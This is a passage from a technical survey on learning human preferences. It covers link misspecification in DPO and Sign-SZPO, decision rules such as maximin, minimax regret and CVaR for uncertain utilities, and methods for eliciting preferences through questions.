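Kallus tested the learners on an artificial problem with ten possible responses, 1,000 comparisons per run and 1,000 runs. The simulated people randomly add a fixed amount s to each utility gap or subtract it, then choose by a logistic link with β = 4. With s = 0 this is the Bradley-Terry model, and people choose the higher-utility response 98% of the time when the gap is 1. With s = 1.5, they choose it 56% of the time when the gap is 1 and 94% of the time when the gap is 2.

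All the methods did well when s was 0, and the orthogonalised learner did best throughout. As s grew, DPO got worse, while the profiled learner's performance stayed roughly flat. Small values of s had little effect on the ranking learner, but it got worse at larger ones. A neural network can't train directly on the exact count of correctly ranked pairs, so the ranking learner uses a logistic loss instead, which Kallus blames for the decline. This substitution turns the learner into a variant of DPO that adds up the scores of two comparisons before applying the loss, and the ranking theorem doesn't cover that variant.

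A second test used a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and treated an existing reward model's scores as the true utility. DPO again did worse as the link moved away from the logistic shape. This time the ranking variant was the steadiest of the new methods. The other two were noisy, even after Kallus mixed 5% of a logistic link into their estimates to stabilise training. The test was small. Each run trained on 100 batches of four comparisons, Kallus averaged the results of four runs, and the evaluation used 64 prompts from the same pool as the training data.

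In both tests a single link generated all the choices, and the artificial test was designed so that the policy class contained the best policy. The tests therefore support the claim that DPO performs worse when it assumes the wrong link, but they don't show how often real people's choices depart from the logistic form or whether one link describes them.

### Using only the sign

Kallus's learners work with a fixed dataset. A learner that can try out new behaviour and ask about it has another option. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, train a policy by asking only which of two policies is better. Each update has three steps:

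1. Add a small random change μv to the policy's parameters θ, where v is a random direction and μ is the size of the change.
2. Run the old and the changed policy, collect a batch of D trajectories from each, and ask which batch is better on average. Do this N times.
3. If the changed policy wins the majority, move θ a step along v. Otherwise move it the opposite way.

For a small μ, the change in the policy's value V is approximately

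V(θ + μv) − V(θ) ≈ μ · ⟨∇V(θ), v⟩

where ∇V(θ) is the direction in which the value rises fastest and the angle brackets multiply the two vectors. The changed policy is better when v points at least partly uphill, so the sign of the difference is enough to choose a step that goes uphill on average. The size of the difference, which a learner could recover only by inverting the link, isn't needed.

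The method assumes that the link is smooth, strictly increasing, and symmetric between the two options. The link's slope must be positive where the utility gap is zero, but the link may be very flat elsewhere, because the method compares policies that are close together. The value must also change smoothly with the parameters.

A majority vote can still favour the wrong policy, as a variation on Zhang and Ying's example shows. Policy A always earns 1. Policy B has a 30% chance of earning 2. Otherwise, it has a 20% chance of earning 5 and an 80% chance of earning nothing. B earns 1.3 on average but beats A in only 44% of single comparisons. If people choose without error, A wins the vote, and asking more people makes this result more certain. With a logistic link and β = 1, B would narrowly win, with 50.7% of the vote. With a linear link, the vote always favours the policy with the higher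 value, as long as the choice rates don't reach 0 or 1.

Larger batches help whatever the link is. When people compare batches of three trajectories without error, B wins 54% of the time. Zhang and Ying prove that the value difference below which the vote may be wrong shrinks at least as fast as H/√D, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in a trajectory. A choice between two large batches is in effect a choice between two gambles, which is the kind of choice decision theorists use to measure utility. But the evaluators have to average over each batch themselves, and Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not do this accurately for large batches.

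Their main theorem bounds the average size of ∇V at a randomly selected update, with later updates less likely to be selected. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

√d · ( √(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D )

where d is the number of parameters, T the number of updates, σ′(0) the link's slope at zero, and ε_D the value difference that a vote on batches of size D may get wrong. Halving the middle term takes 16 times as many comparisons per update. The factor √d is about 77 for a robot policy with 6,000 parameters and over 30,000 for a language model with a billion. Even when the bound is small, it guarantees only that small changes no longer improve the policy much. A very different policy might be far better.

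### Robot control

Zhang and Ying trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with preferences from 101 simulated evaluators. All the rival methods that use a link assumed it was logistic. The table shows the average return (total reward per run) of the final policy over 50 repetitions.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic choices | HalfCheetah, linear choices | Hopper, logistic choices | Hopper, linear choices |
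|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG (also estimates the size of the difference) | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy (keeps whichever policy wins) | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

ZPG, an earlier method by the same authors, is the most informative comparison because it differs from Sign-SZPO mainly in using the link. When the link changed from logistic to linear, ZPG's score fell by 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by fewer than 50 on each. ZPG still learned well, because a wrong link distorts the size of its steps but leaves their direction correct. The reward-model method did badly even when its link was right, so its low scores are weak evidence about the effect of a wrong link.

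Changing the link also made the evaluators less sensitive to small differences. The settings that Zhang and Ying report imply that, for differences near zero, the choice rate rose about a third more slowly on HalfCheetah and a fifth more slowly on Hopper. This may explain some of ZPG's loss, although Sign-SZPO handled the same evaluators.

The experiments used single trajectories instead of batches, which worked because the robots' environments are almost deterministic. In a grid world where half of all moves are subject to random disturbances, Sign-SZPO nearly matched the best rival under logistic choices. Under linear choices it learned faster than ZPG, which eventually reached a similar return.

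### What replaces the link

Each method gives up some knowledge of the link and needs something else in return.

| Method | Assumption about the link | What else it needs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and Jin | Known, with a minimum slope | The true reward in the learner's class | A nearly optimal policy |
| Kallus | Increasing, and the same for all comparisons | The best policy in the class, and a rich set of comparisons | The best policy within the divergence budget |
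| Maximum score | The better response wins more than half the time | A very simple index | The index, up to scale |
| Zhang and Ying | Increasing, symmetric, and the same for all comparisons | New trajectories at every update, and people who can judge batches | A policy that small changes don't improve much |

Kallus's approach is the natural candidate for an existing dataset of comparisons between language model responses. Its assumption most worth checking is that the link between utility and choice is the same for all comparisons. Developers could test this by estimating the link separately for different kinds of prompt, but they would need a shared unit of utility to compare the results. Stated amounts of money, like those Whitfill and Slocum collected, could provide one.

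Leaving the link unknown also lets the model fit more patterns of choice, though not all of them. Suppose a person chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then implies that they choose x over z 90.3% of the time. A model with an unknown increasing link also allows 85%, but not 75%, because the utility gap between x and z must be larger than the gap between y and z. If the true rate is 75%, the assumption that one utility and one link explain all three choices is wrong, and a better estimate of the link can't fix it.

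## Rules for choosing when several utilities remain possible

Even a learner that models people's choices correctly will usually find several utilities that fit the comparisons, and it still has to choose an option. In the 1940s and 1950s, statisticians and economists studied how to act without knowing the state of the world. Their three main rules apply here if we treat each candidate utility as a possible state.

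Suppose a language model can give a long technical answer (A), a shorter one (B) or a brief plain one (C). Two utilities fit the feedback. Under u₁ the user wants detail, and under u₂ the user wants simplicity.

| | Value under u₁ | Value under u₂ | Worst value | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

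### The case for each rule

**Maximin** chooses the option with the highest worst-case value over the set U of candidate utilities:

x = argmax over x of [ min over u in U of u(x) ]

It picks C, which is worth 0.4 whichever utility is right. According to *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024), the statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule in 1945 and 1950 for people who have no probabilities to work with. *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* (Wu and Xu, 2022) traces its use with unknown utilities to Maccheroni's *Maxmin under risk* (2002). Maccheroni's theorem gives the exact conditions under which a person's preferences between lotteries look as if the person judged each lottery by its lowest expected utility over a set of utilities. The theorem describes a cautious person unsure of their own tastes. It shows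 that the rule is coherent, but not that a learner should be that cautious on someone else's behalf.

**Minimax regret** chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest:

x = argmin over x of [ max over u in U of ( max over y of u(y) − u(x) ) ]

Minimax regret picks B, because no other option can be better than B by more than 0.3. Leonard Savage suggested the rule in a 1951 review of Wald's book. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) argues for it on the grounds that it penalises a policy under some reward only if another policy would do better under that reward. Maximin has no such restriction, so it picks C to protect the user under u₂, where the options differ by at most 0.4, and gives up 0.6 under u₁.

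Regan and Boutilier compared minimax regret with maximin on 20 random planning problems in which a simulated user answered questions about the rewards. The minimax regret policies came much closer to the best policy for the true reward. This test is fair to both rules because, once the reward is known, the policy with the lowest regret also has the highest value. But the true rewards were drawn at random, so the result applies to typical cases rather than the worst cases maximin is meant for.

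**The Bayesian average** gives each candidate utility a probability p(u) and chooses the option with the highest expected value:

x = argmax over x of [ sum over u in U of p(u) · u(x) ]

A and B tie when the probabilities are equal. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes averaging over the possible utilities as potentially compelling when the decision maker has a credible prior, meaning probabilities they can defend before seeing the data. The rule is also easy to apply, because an average of utilities is itself a utility and the learner can plan with it as if it were known. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which studies robots whose designers specified the wrong reward, presents this as a drawback, because the robot then ignores the uncertainty it has inferred. For example, an option certain to be worth 0.5 ties with one equally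 likely to be worth 1 or 0.

### Randomising

A policy can also mix options. If the model gives A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, its expected value is 0.8 under u₁ and 0.2 under u₂. Its regret is 0.2 in both cases, whereas B alone has a maximum regret of 0.3. No other mixture has a lower maximum regret.

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that this is a general feature of choices between two options when each is better under some candidate. Let M_A be the largest amount by which A can beat B, and M_B the largest amount by which B can beat A. The smallest worst-case regret without mixing is the lower of the two numbers. With mixing it is

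M_A · M_B / (M_A + M_B)

If A and B were the only options, both numbers would be 0.3, and an even mixture would halve the worst regret to 0.15.

These guarantees hold only on average. Under u₂, the best mixture of A and B still gives a third of users an answer worth nothing to them. That may be acceptable for a model that answers many low-stakes questions, but it is harder to justify when one person asks about a medical emergency. Mixing doesn't improve the maximin value in this example, because C already guarantees 0.4 and no option is worth more than that under u₂.

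### Worst-case value needs a baseline

Adding 0.5 to every score under u₂ doesn't change the user's preferences, even between lotteries. But the options now score (1.0, 0.5), (0.7, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.9), so the worst values are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, and maximin switches from C to B. Regret stays the same because the best score under u₂ also rises by 0.5. The Bayesian ranking stays the same too, since every average rises by 0.25.

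This is a serious problem for preference learning because comparisons leave such a constant undetermined for every prompt. The result of applying maximin to raw scores can therefore depend on these constants.

The usual solution is to measure each option's gain over a baseline, such as the reference policy, so that any constant added to a utility cancels. Minimax regret can be seen as a special case in which the baseline is the best available option under each utility, so it doesn't require choosing a separate baseline.

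Maximin's choice depends on the baseline, however. If the baseline is C, the gains are (0.6, −0.4) for A and (0.3, −0.1) for B, so maximin stays with C. If the baseline is B, maximin picks B, and if it is A, maximin picks A. *Inverse Reward Design* explains that once the baseline scores zero under every candidate utility, another option can have a positive worst-case gain only if it is better than the baseline under all of them. A baseline that mixes the options leaves more room for improvement. For example, a reference policy that gives each answer a third of the time is worth 0.7 under u₁ and 0.23 under u₂, so B is at least as good under both.

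*Inverse Reward Design* tested three baselines in a grid world that contained lava, which was absent from the robot's training environment. The best baseline was the average behaviour that the designer's reward produced in training. The other two were the robot's starting position and a measure of how much reward was available overall. The authors suggest that the training baseline performed best because the training and test environments were similar, and they expect the right choice to vary. They also note that a robot using worst-case planning would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

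Economists have studied a related problem in decisions about new treatments. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that maximin, which Savage had called "ultrapessimistic", typically keeps the status quo regardless of the trial data.

### Regret depends on the other options

Suppose the model can also give a fourth answer, D, which scores (0, 1.0). The best available value under u₂ rises from 0.4 to 1.0, so B's regret under u₂ rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The largest regrets are now 1.0 for A, 0.7 for B, 0.6 for C and 1.0 for D. Among unmixed options, adding D switches the minimax regret choice from B to C, even though the rule doesn't choose D and the values of B and C haven't changed.

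Many decision theorists think that adding an option should never change the ranking of the others. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, replies that this condition is not a virtue in itself. When a single option minimises the worst regret, no other option can be at least as good under every utility and better under at least one, so Manski sees no sound reason to reject minimax regret. Letting the learner randomise also helps. An even mixture of A and D has a worst regret of 0.5, lower than C's, so D is no longer irrelevant.

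For a language model, the options are all the policies the developer allows. If the developer lets policies move further from the reference policy, the best achievable value under one utility can rise, which can change which of the original policies has the smallest worst-case regret.

No rule can avoid both problems and also meet a set of conditions that maximin and minimax regret share. This follows from results in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006), which extends Milnor's later results. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, had compared rules of this kind by the axioms they satisfy. The shared conditions include that the names of the candidates don't matter and that listing a candidate twice changes nothing. Among rules that meet all the shared conditions, maximin is the only one that satisfies a weak independence condition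 and keeps its ranking whenever someone adds an option. If the independence condition is strengthened to rule out any effect from constants like the 0.5 above, only minimax regret satisfies it and also ignores added options that are never the sole best under any candidate.

The Bayesian average solves both problems because it violates one of the shared conditions. If a developer lists u₂ twice and gives all three entries equal weight, the averages become 0.33 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.40 for C, so B no longer ties with A. Equal weights are therefore less neutral than they look, because their effect depends on how finely someone has divided the possibilities.

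### Where the prior comes from

Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give an example in which a small change in the prior changes the decision. A delivery robot falls down some stairs and breaks either one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't. It can carry on, go back for new cupcakes, or stop and check at some loss of utility. If both possibilities are equally likely, checking has the highest expected utility. If ten broken cupcakes are 51% likely, going back is best, and if one is 51% likely, carrying on is best.

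The choice between A, B and C behaves similarly. The Bayesian rule picks A if u₁ is more than 50% likely, B if it is between 25% and 50% likely, and C if it is less than 25% likely. At 51%, A beats B by only 0.006 on average, so someone who trusts the prior loses almost nothing by picking B instead. The choice matters more to someone who doesn't trust the prior, because picking A over B gains 0.3 if u₁ is true and loses 0.3 if it isn't.

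Maximin and minimax regret avoid the prior, but they also ignore useful evidence. Noisy choices never completely rule out a utility, so both rules can treat one that barely fits the data the same as the one that fits best. As a compromise, Halpern and Leung propose multiplying the regret under each hypothesis by a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the hypothesis predicted the data. Suppose new comparisons are twice as probable under u₁ as under u₂, so the weights are 1 and 0.5. The largest weighted regrets are then 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C, and the rule picks A. If all the data come from one stable source, the weights eventually concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth, and the rule approaches ordinary expected utility.

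### Averaging the worst cases

Another compromise keeps the prior but focuses on bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average value over the worst 1 − α share of the probability. With α = 0.95, for example, it averages the worst 5%. A formula that also works for a short list of candidates is

CVaR_α(x) = max over σ of [ σ − E[(σ − u(x))₊] / (1 − α) ]

where E is the average under the prior, and (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Setting α = 0 gives the Bayesian average. As α approaches 1, the rule approaches maximin over the candidates that have positive probability.

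In the original example, with α = 0.2 and an even prior, CVaR averages each option's scores over the worst 80% of the probability. This includes all 50 percentage points for the utility that gives the option its lower score and 30 of the 50 for the other utility. B therefore scores (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7)/0.8 = 0.45, compared with 0.375 for A and 0.4 for C, so B is best. If the average covers less than the worst two thirds, C is best. CVaR still needs a prior. It also needs a baseline, because constants added to the utilities affect which cases count as the worst.

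Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use CVaR for robots that learn from demonstrations. Their method, BROIL, first estimates how probable different rewards are given the demonstrations. It then finds the policy that maximises

λ · E[ψ] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ]

where λ sets the balance between average performance and caution (it is unrelated to the λ in the RLHF penalty). The quantity ψ can be the policy's value, or its value minus the demonstrator's. The second version is called "baseline regret", although it compares the policy with the demonstrator instead of with the best possible policy. For a finite sample of rewards, the whole problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The authors solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

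In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace machine parts. Neglecting a machine is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced anything. With λ = 0 and α = 0.99, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in the middle-aged ones. Intermediate values of λ slightly reduced the average value but greatly improved the worst 1% of cases.

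The second test was a grid world where a single demonstration stayed on white cells and avoided red ones, without showing how bad red was. When λ was 0, the baseline-regret version avoided red completely, while the plain-value version took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might also be penalized and a longer route crosses more of them. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adds that the baseline-regret version can still outperform the demonstrator. It imitates the demonstration where the reward is very uncertain and departs from it where the learner is confident about what is good or bad.

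Both versions beat an earlier maximin method and a risk-neutral one in the grid world. But Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the same probability distribution over rewards that BROIL optimised for. The result shows that the optimisation works, but it doesn't show that the distribution gave enough weight to the demonstrator's actual reward.

### Why regret is harder to compute

In Regan and Boutilier's random problems, there are 50 unknown rewards (ten situations with five actions each), and each lies between a lower and an upper bound. A policy's worst-case value is easy to find because the worst case sets every reward to its lower bound. Maximin therefore amounts to ordinary planning with the lower bounds. This makes it cautious, since an action worth anywhere from 0 to 100 counts as worth 0.

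Finding a policy's maximum regret means searching for the reward function and rival policy that together give the rival its largest advantage. The objective multiplies the unknown rewards by the unknown rival policy, so the problem is no longer a linear program. The worst case always lies at a corner of the set of rewards, where every reward is at one of its bounds, but 50 rewards give 2⁵⁰ corners, or about a million billion.

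Regan and Boutilier avoid listing them all by alternating between two steps. The first finds the best policy against a short list of threats, each consisting of a reward function and a rival policy. The second finds the threat that gives this policy the most regret and adds it to the list. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the list starts with u₁ and its best option, A. The first step picks A, and the second adds u₂ and C, because under u₂ C is better than A by 0.4. With both threats on the list, the first step finds the mixture of one third A and two thirds B. No threat gives this mixture a regret above 0.2, so the procedure stops.

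The second step is the slow one because it requires a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every combination of situation and action. Exact solutions were therefore feasible only for small problems. A faster approximation that allows fractions instead of yes-or-no values had an average error well below 10%. The difficulty largely disappears if the learner considers only a short list of utilities, such as a handful of reward models, because it can then find the best policy for each one separately and use those policies' values to calculate regret.

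### The unit of utility

All three rules also depend on the scale of each candidate utility. Multiplying u₂ by 10 leaves the user's preferences unchanged, even between lotteries, but it changes every rule's answer:

| Rule | Original scores | u₂ multiplied by 10 | Each utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | C | B | B |
| Minimax regret (unmixed) | B | C | B |
| Even average | A or B | C | B |

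Boutilier (2003) warned about this problem for averages, and the table shows that avoiding probabilities doesn't solve it. Bradley-Terry choices don't determine the unit of utility either, unless β is known.

The last column gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, a common convention that *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) also adopts. All three rules then choose B, but this changes if D is also available. D becomes the worst outcome under u₁ and the best under u₂, so rescaling returns the original scores and maximin switches from B to C. The convention therefore makes maximin depend on the other available options, as regret does.

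The convention is easier to defend if the person can say which outcome is definitely best and which is definitely worst. Every candidate utility then has the same two end points, which fix its constant and its unit. Even so, a developer who scaled the utilities by a different pair of outcomes might choose a different option.

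## Narrowing the set of utilities by asking questions

A learner that can question the person can narrow the feasible set, because each answer can rule out some utilities. But people tire quickly, so the learner has to choose its questions carefully. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) put a typical survey of pairwise comparisons at about ten questions in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*.

### From answers to a decision

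Preference robust optimisation is maximin with a feasible set built from people's answers to questions about lotteries. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* (Armbruster and Delage, 2015) combines these answers with general assumptions about the utility. Two common assumptions are that utility increases with money and that it is concave, meaning each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. A person with a concave utility is risk averse.

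Suppose a person can choose between 60 dollars for certain and a gamble with a 65% chance of 100 dollars and otherwise nothing. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, the gamble is worth 0.65 under every utility. A concave curve never falls below the straight line between its end points, so the sure 60 dollars is worth at least 0.60. Its worst-case value is therefore 0.60, which is less than 0.65, so maximin picks the gamble.

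The learner now asks whether the person would rather have a sure 40 or an even chance of 100 or nothing. She prefers the sure 40, so u(40) ≥ 0.5. The curve can't dip below the line from that point to u(100) = 1 either, which gives

u(60) ≥ 0.5 + (20/60) · 0.5 ≈ 0.667

The robust choice changes to the sure 60. The opposite answer would not have changed the choice, because a linear utility would still fit and the sure 60 could still be worth only 0.60.

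Infinitely many increasing concave curves fit her answer, but a linear program can find the worst one. Only the utilities of the amounts that appear in the lotteries matter, so the unknowns here are u(40) and u(60). Her answer is a linear inequality because expected utility is a sum weighted by known probabilities. Concavity is linear too, since it only requires that the slope never rises from one amount to the next. The learner therefore minimises u(60) subject to

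u(40) ≥ 0.5

u(40)/40 ≥ (u(60) − u(40))/20 ≥ (1 − u(60))/40 ≥ 0

Any solution corresponds to a real concave utility, because joining the points with straight lines produces one.

With a short list of options, the learner solves one such program for each. This isn't possible when the options form a continuous range, such as how much to invest in each of several funds. However, every linear minimisation has a matching maximisation, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The learner can therefore replace the search for the worst utility with its dual, which leaves a single maximisation over decisions and dual variables. This is still a linear program if the payoffs depend linearly on the decision.

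This convenience depends on concavity. Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018), in *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*, study outcomes with several attributes and assume only that a mixture of two prospects is at least as good as the worse of the two. This weaker assumption also covers people who take risks to reach a target, but it requires a mixed-integer program, which is harder to solve.

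When a decision has several stages, a learner that maximizes guaranteed expected utility can also abandon its own plan. Suppose two utilities, u₁ and u₂, fit the human's answers, and a fair coin toss determines the learner's options. After heads, the learner can choose X, worth 1 under u₁ and 0 under u₂, or Y, worth 0.4 under both. After tails, the only outcome is worth 0 under u₁ and 1 under u₂. Before the toss, planning to choose X guarantees an expected utility of 0.5, while planning to choose Y guarantees only 0.2. But once the coin lands heads, X guarantees 0 and Y guarantees 0.4, so the learner switches to Y.

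Liu, Chen and Xu (2021) show in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* that such conflicts disappear if the worst-case utility is allowed to depend on what has happened so far. The learner then plans Y from the start, but does so to protect a person whose utility changes with the coin in the most damaging way. Asking a question that separates u₁ from u₂ would make this extra caution unnecessary.

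### Asking where the regret is

Calculating minimax regret helps to choose questions because it identifies both an option and the utility under which choosing that option would cause the most regret. Before any questions, u(60) lies between 0.60 and 1. The sure 60 can therefore fall short of the gamble by at most 0.05, while the gamble can fall short of the sure 60 by up to 0.35, so the sure 60 is the minimax regret choice. The regret of 0.05 occurs if the utility is a straight line, in which case the gamble is better. Asking the person to choose between the two brings the regret to zero, whichever they choose.

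With two options, this amounts to letting the person decide. The method is more useful when there are too many options to compare, or when each option is a policy covering hundreds of situations. Regan and Boutilier developed it for sequential decisions, building on work on one-off decisions that Boutilier and three colleagues published in 2006. The learner starts with a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each action in each situation, then repeats four steps:

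1. Find the policy f with the smallest maximum regret, the reward function that causes this regret, and the rival policy g that is best under that reward function.
2. Stop if the regret is below a chosen tolerance.
3. Otherwise, pick one of the unknown rewards and ask whether it is at least b, the midpoint between its bounds.
4. Replace one of the bounds with b, depending on the answer.

Instead of asking for a numerical judgement in step 3, the learner can rephrase the question as a choice between an outcome for certain and a gamble on better and worse outcomes.

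In step 3, the learner multiplies the width of each reward's interval by how often f or g collects that reward, and picks the reward with the largest product. If f collects a reward ten times and the reward's interval is 0.2 wide, the product is 2. If f and g collect another reward at most once and its interval is 1 wide, the product is at most 1, so the learner asks about the first reward even though its interval is narrower. A reward that neither policy collects can't affect the regret between them, however uncertain it is.

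In the 20 random problems from the earlier comparison with maximin, each with 50 unknown rewards, this procedure reduced the maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 answers on average. Halving every interval four times would take 200. The procedure found a nearly optimal policy within 50 answers, but needed the rest to prove that the policy was good. When it had proved the policy optimal, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. A rule that always asked about the widest interval cut the total length to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

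Regan and Boutilier also simulated the allocation of computing resources between two servers, a problem with 900 rewards. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 answers, and the questions covered only about 12% of the rewards, compared with 68% for questions guided by maximin. For this larger problem they used their faster approximation, which can underestimate regret and so could make a learner stop too early. In both tests, the simulated users never made mistakes.

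### Planning the whole questionnaire

Regan and Boutilier's rule picks each question without considering the ones that might follow. Vayanos and colleagues instead choose a set of questions to get the best final recommendation, assuming that the answers turn out as unhelpful as possible:

max over questions [ min over answers [ max over options x [ min over u in U of u(x) ] ] ]

Here U is the set of utilities that fit the answers. They also solve a version that minimises regret. The learner can fix all the questions in advance, which suits paper surveys, or adapt each question to the previous answers. The fixed version has an exact solution, but the program grows exponentially with the number of questions. For the adaptive version, they solve a series of fixed problems as the answers come in, which gives a cautious approximation.

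The best question to ask can depend on whether we use worst-case value or regret. In the example with the sure 60, no question is certain to raise the guaranteed value above the gamble's 0.65, because any question may get an answer that fits a straight-line utility. Worst-case value therefore gives no reason to prefer one question to another. Regret favors asking for a direct comparison of the sure 60 with the gamble over asking about the sure 40, because only the direct comparison is certain to remove the regret of 0.05.

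In tests on synthetic data, these questionnaires produced recommendations with better worst-case utility, regret and rank than existing methods did. The intended users include housing agencies in places like Los Angeles, where over 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and 22,769 housing units became available in a year. Vayanos and colleagues used historical data to generate candidate policies that differed in fairness, efficiency and interpretability. An official can compare two such policies much more easily than they can state exact weights for the three goals.

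### Splitting the utility in half

A learner that doesn't know which decision it will face can try to narrow the range of possible utilities for every amount. In *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) ask the person to choose between a sure amount and a chance p of the best outcome. They pick the amount whose utility has the widest range of possible values and set p to the middle of that range, so either answer halves the range.

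Suppose a person's utility for money is concave, with u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, and its slope never exceeds 0.1 per dollar. The utility of 10 dollars could then be between 0.1 and 1, a wider range than for any other amount. The learner therefore asks whether she prefers a sure 10 dollars or a 55% chance of 100. If she takes the sure 10, the area between the highest and lowest possible utility curves halves. An older method picks the sure amount at random. If it picked 70 and she again preferred the sure amount, the area would shrink by only 17%.

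Chen and colleagues prove that, if the person makes no mistakes, their questions eventually rule out every utility except the true one. With the steepness limit above, the proof guarantees an error below 0.1 everywhere after about 4,400 answers. In their numerical tests, however, the set shrank much faster than with three competing methods.

### Asking only when candidate rewards disagree

Wang, Liu and Jin use a similar idea to prove that comparisons can lead to a nearly optimal policy. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs a numerical reward for each trajectory it tries, so they place an interface between the algorithm and the person to supply this number. The interface keeps a set of candidate reward functions and a fixed baseline trajectory.

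For each new trajectory, the interface calculates its advantage over the baseline under every candidate. If the results all lie between, say, 0.80 and 0.85, it returns one of them without asking the person. If they range from −0.5 to 0.9, it asks the person to compare the new trajectory with the baseline several times. It then uses the known link to convert the choice rate into an advantage, returns this number and discards the candidates that fit the accumulated answers badly.

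The number of times the interface has to consult the person depends on the complexity of the reward class, not the number of trajectories. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Unlike Regan and Boutilier's method, the interface doesn't check whether a disagreement affects the decision, so it may ask exactly how bad a trajectory is even when it is far worse than the best policy under every candidate. It also needs repeated answers about the same pair.

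### What decisions under uncertainty reveal

Sometimes a learner can only watch people make decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies inverse decision theory, in which the learner observes a person's yes-or-no decisions and infers how the person weighs two kinds of mistake.

Their main example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating a patient who isn't having one, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat a patient who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, then treating costs (1 − q)c on average and not treating costs q(1 − c). Treating is at least as good when

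(1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c), which simplifies to q ≥ c

The doctor's threshold therefore reveals her preference. If she treats every patient with at least a 20% risk, then c = 0.2, and she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

If the doctor had a perfect test for heart attacks, q would always be 0 or 1. Doctors with any c between 0 and 1 would then make the same decisions, so watching more decisions would reveal nothing about c. When cases are uncertain, the number of decisions needed to estimate c to within ε is proportional to 1/(p_c · ε), where p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 370 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. A learner that could choose the cases would need only six decisions, because each one could halve the range of possible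 values of c.

Skalse and colleagues showed that people's mistakes can reveal strength of preference. This doctor makes no mistakes, but her decisions still reveal it because each uncertain case is a choice between two lotteries, like the question about the sure 40.

Laidlaw and Russell suggest that observed decisions may reflect preferences more accurately than answers to questions, because people may treat risks they read about differently from risks they experience. But their method requires both the learner and the doctor to know the true probabilities. If the doctor treats patients with a true risk of 20% because she thinks their risk is 40%, the learner will infer c = 0.2 when her actual value is 0.4. However, the learner can still find c if the doctor ignores some test results but makes the best use of the rest, as long as the learner knows which results she ignores. If a smoothness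 condition also holds, the learner can find c even without knowing this.

### When answers are wrong

One mistaken answer can permanently exclude the true utility from the feasible set. Chen and colleagues warn that this can happen with their method, which assumes error-free answers. Such mistakes are likely because questions that split the set evenly tend to bring the person closer and closer to indifference. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 10, a person facing a utility gap of 0.05 picks the better option only 62% of the time.

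The simplest way to allow for errors in the answers is to loosen each constraint by a tolerance δ. A preference for the sure 40 over an even chance of 100 then implies only that u(40) ≥ 0.5 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the utility of the sure 60 could be as low as 0.633, and the robust choice is the gamble again. This happens for any tolerance above 0.025, so even a small allowance for error can undo what the learner gained by asking. Vayanos and colleagues instead limit the errors jointly, which excludes implausible combinations such as a large error in every answer.

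Some methods that need few questions are more sensitive to noisy answers than others. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, simulated people whose utility was a weighted sum of six attributes. A method that needs close to the theoretical minimum number of questions degraded most when the answers became noisy. Their own method needed nearly as few questions and ended with 30% less error.

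### When the options change

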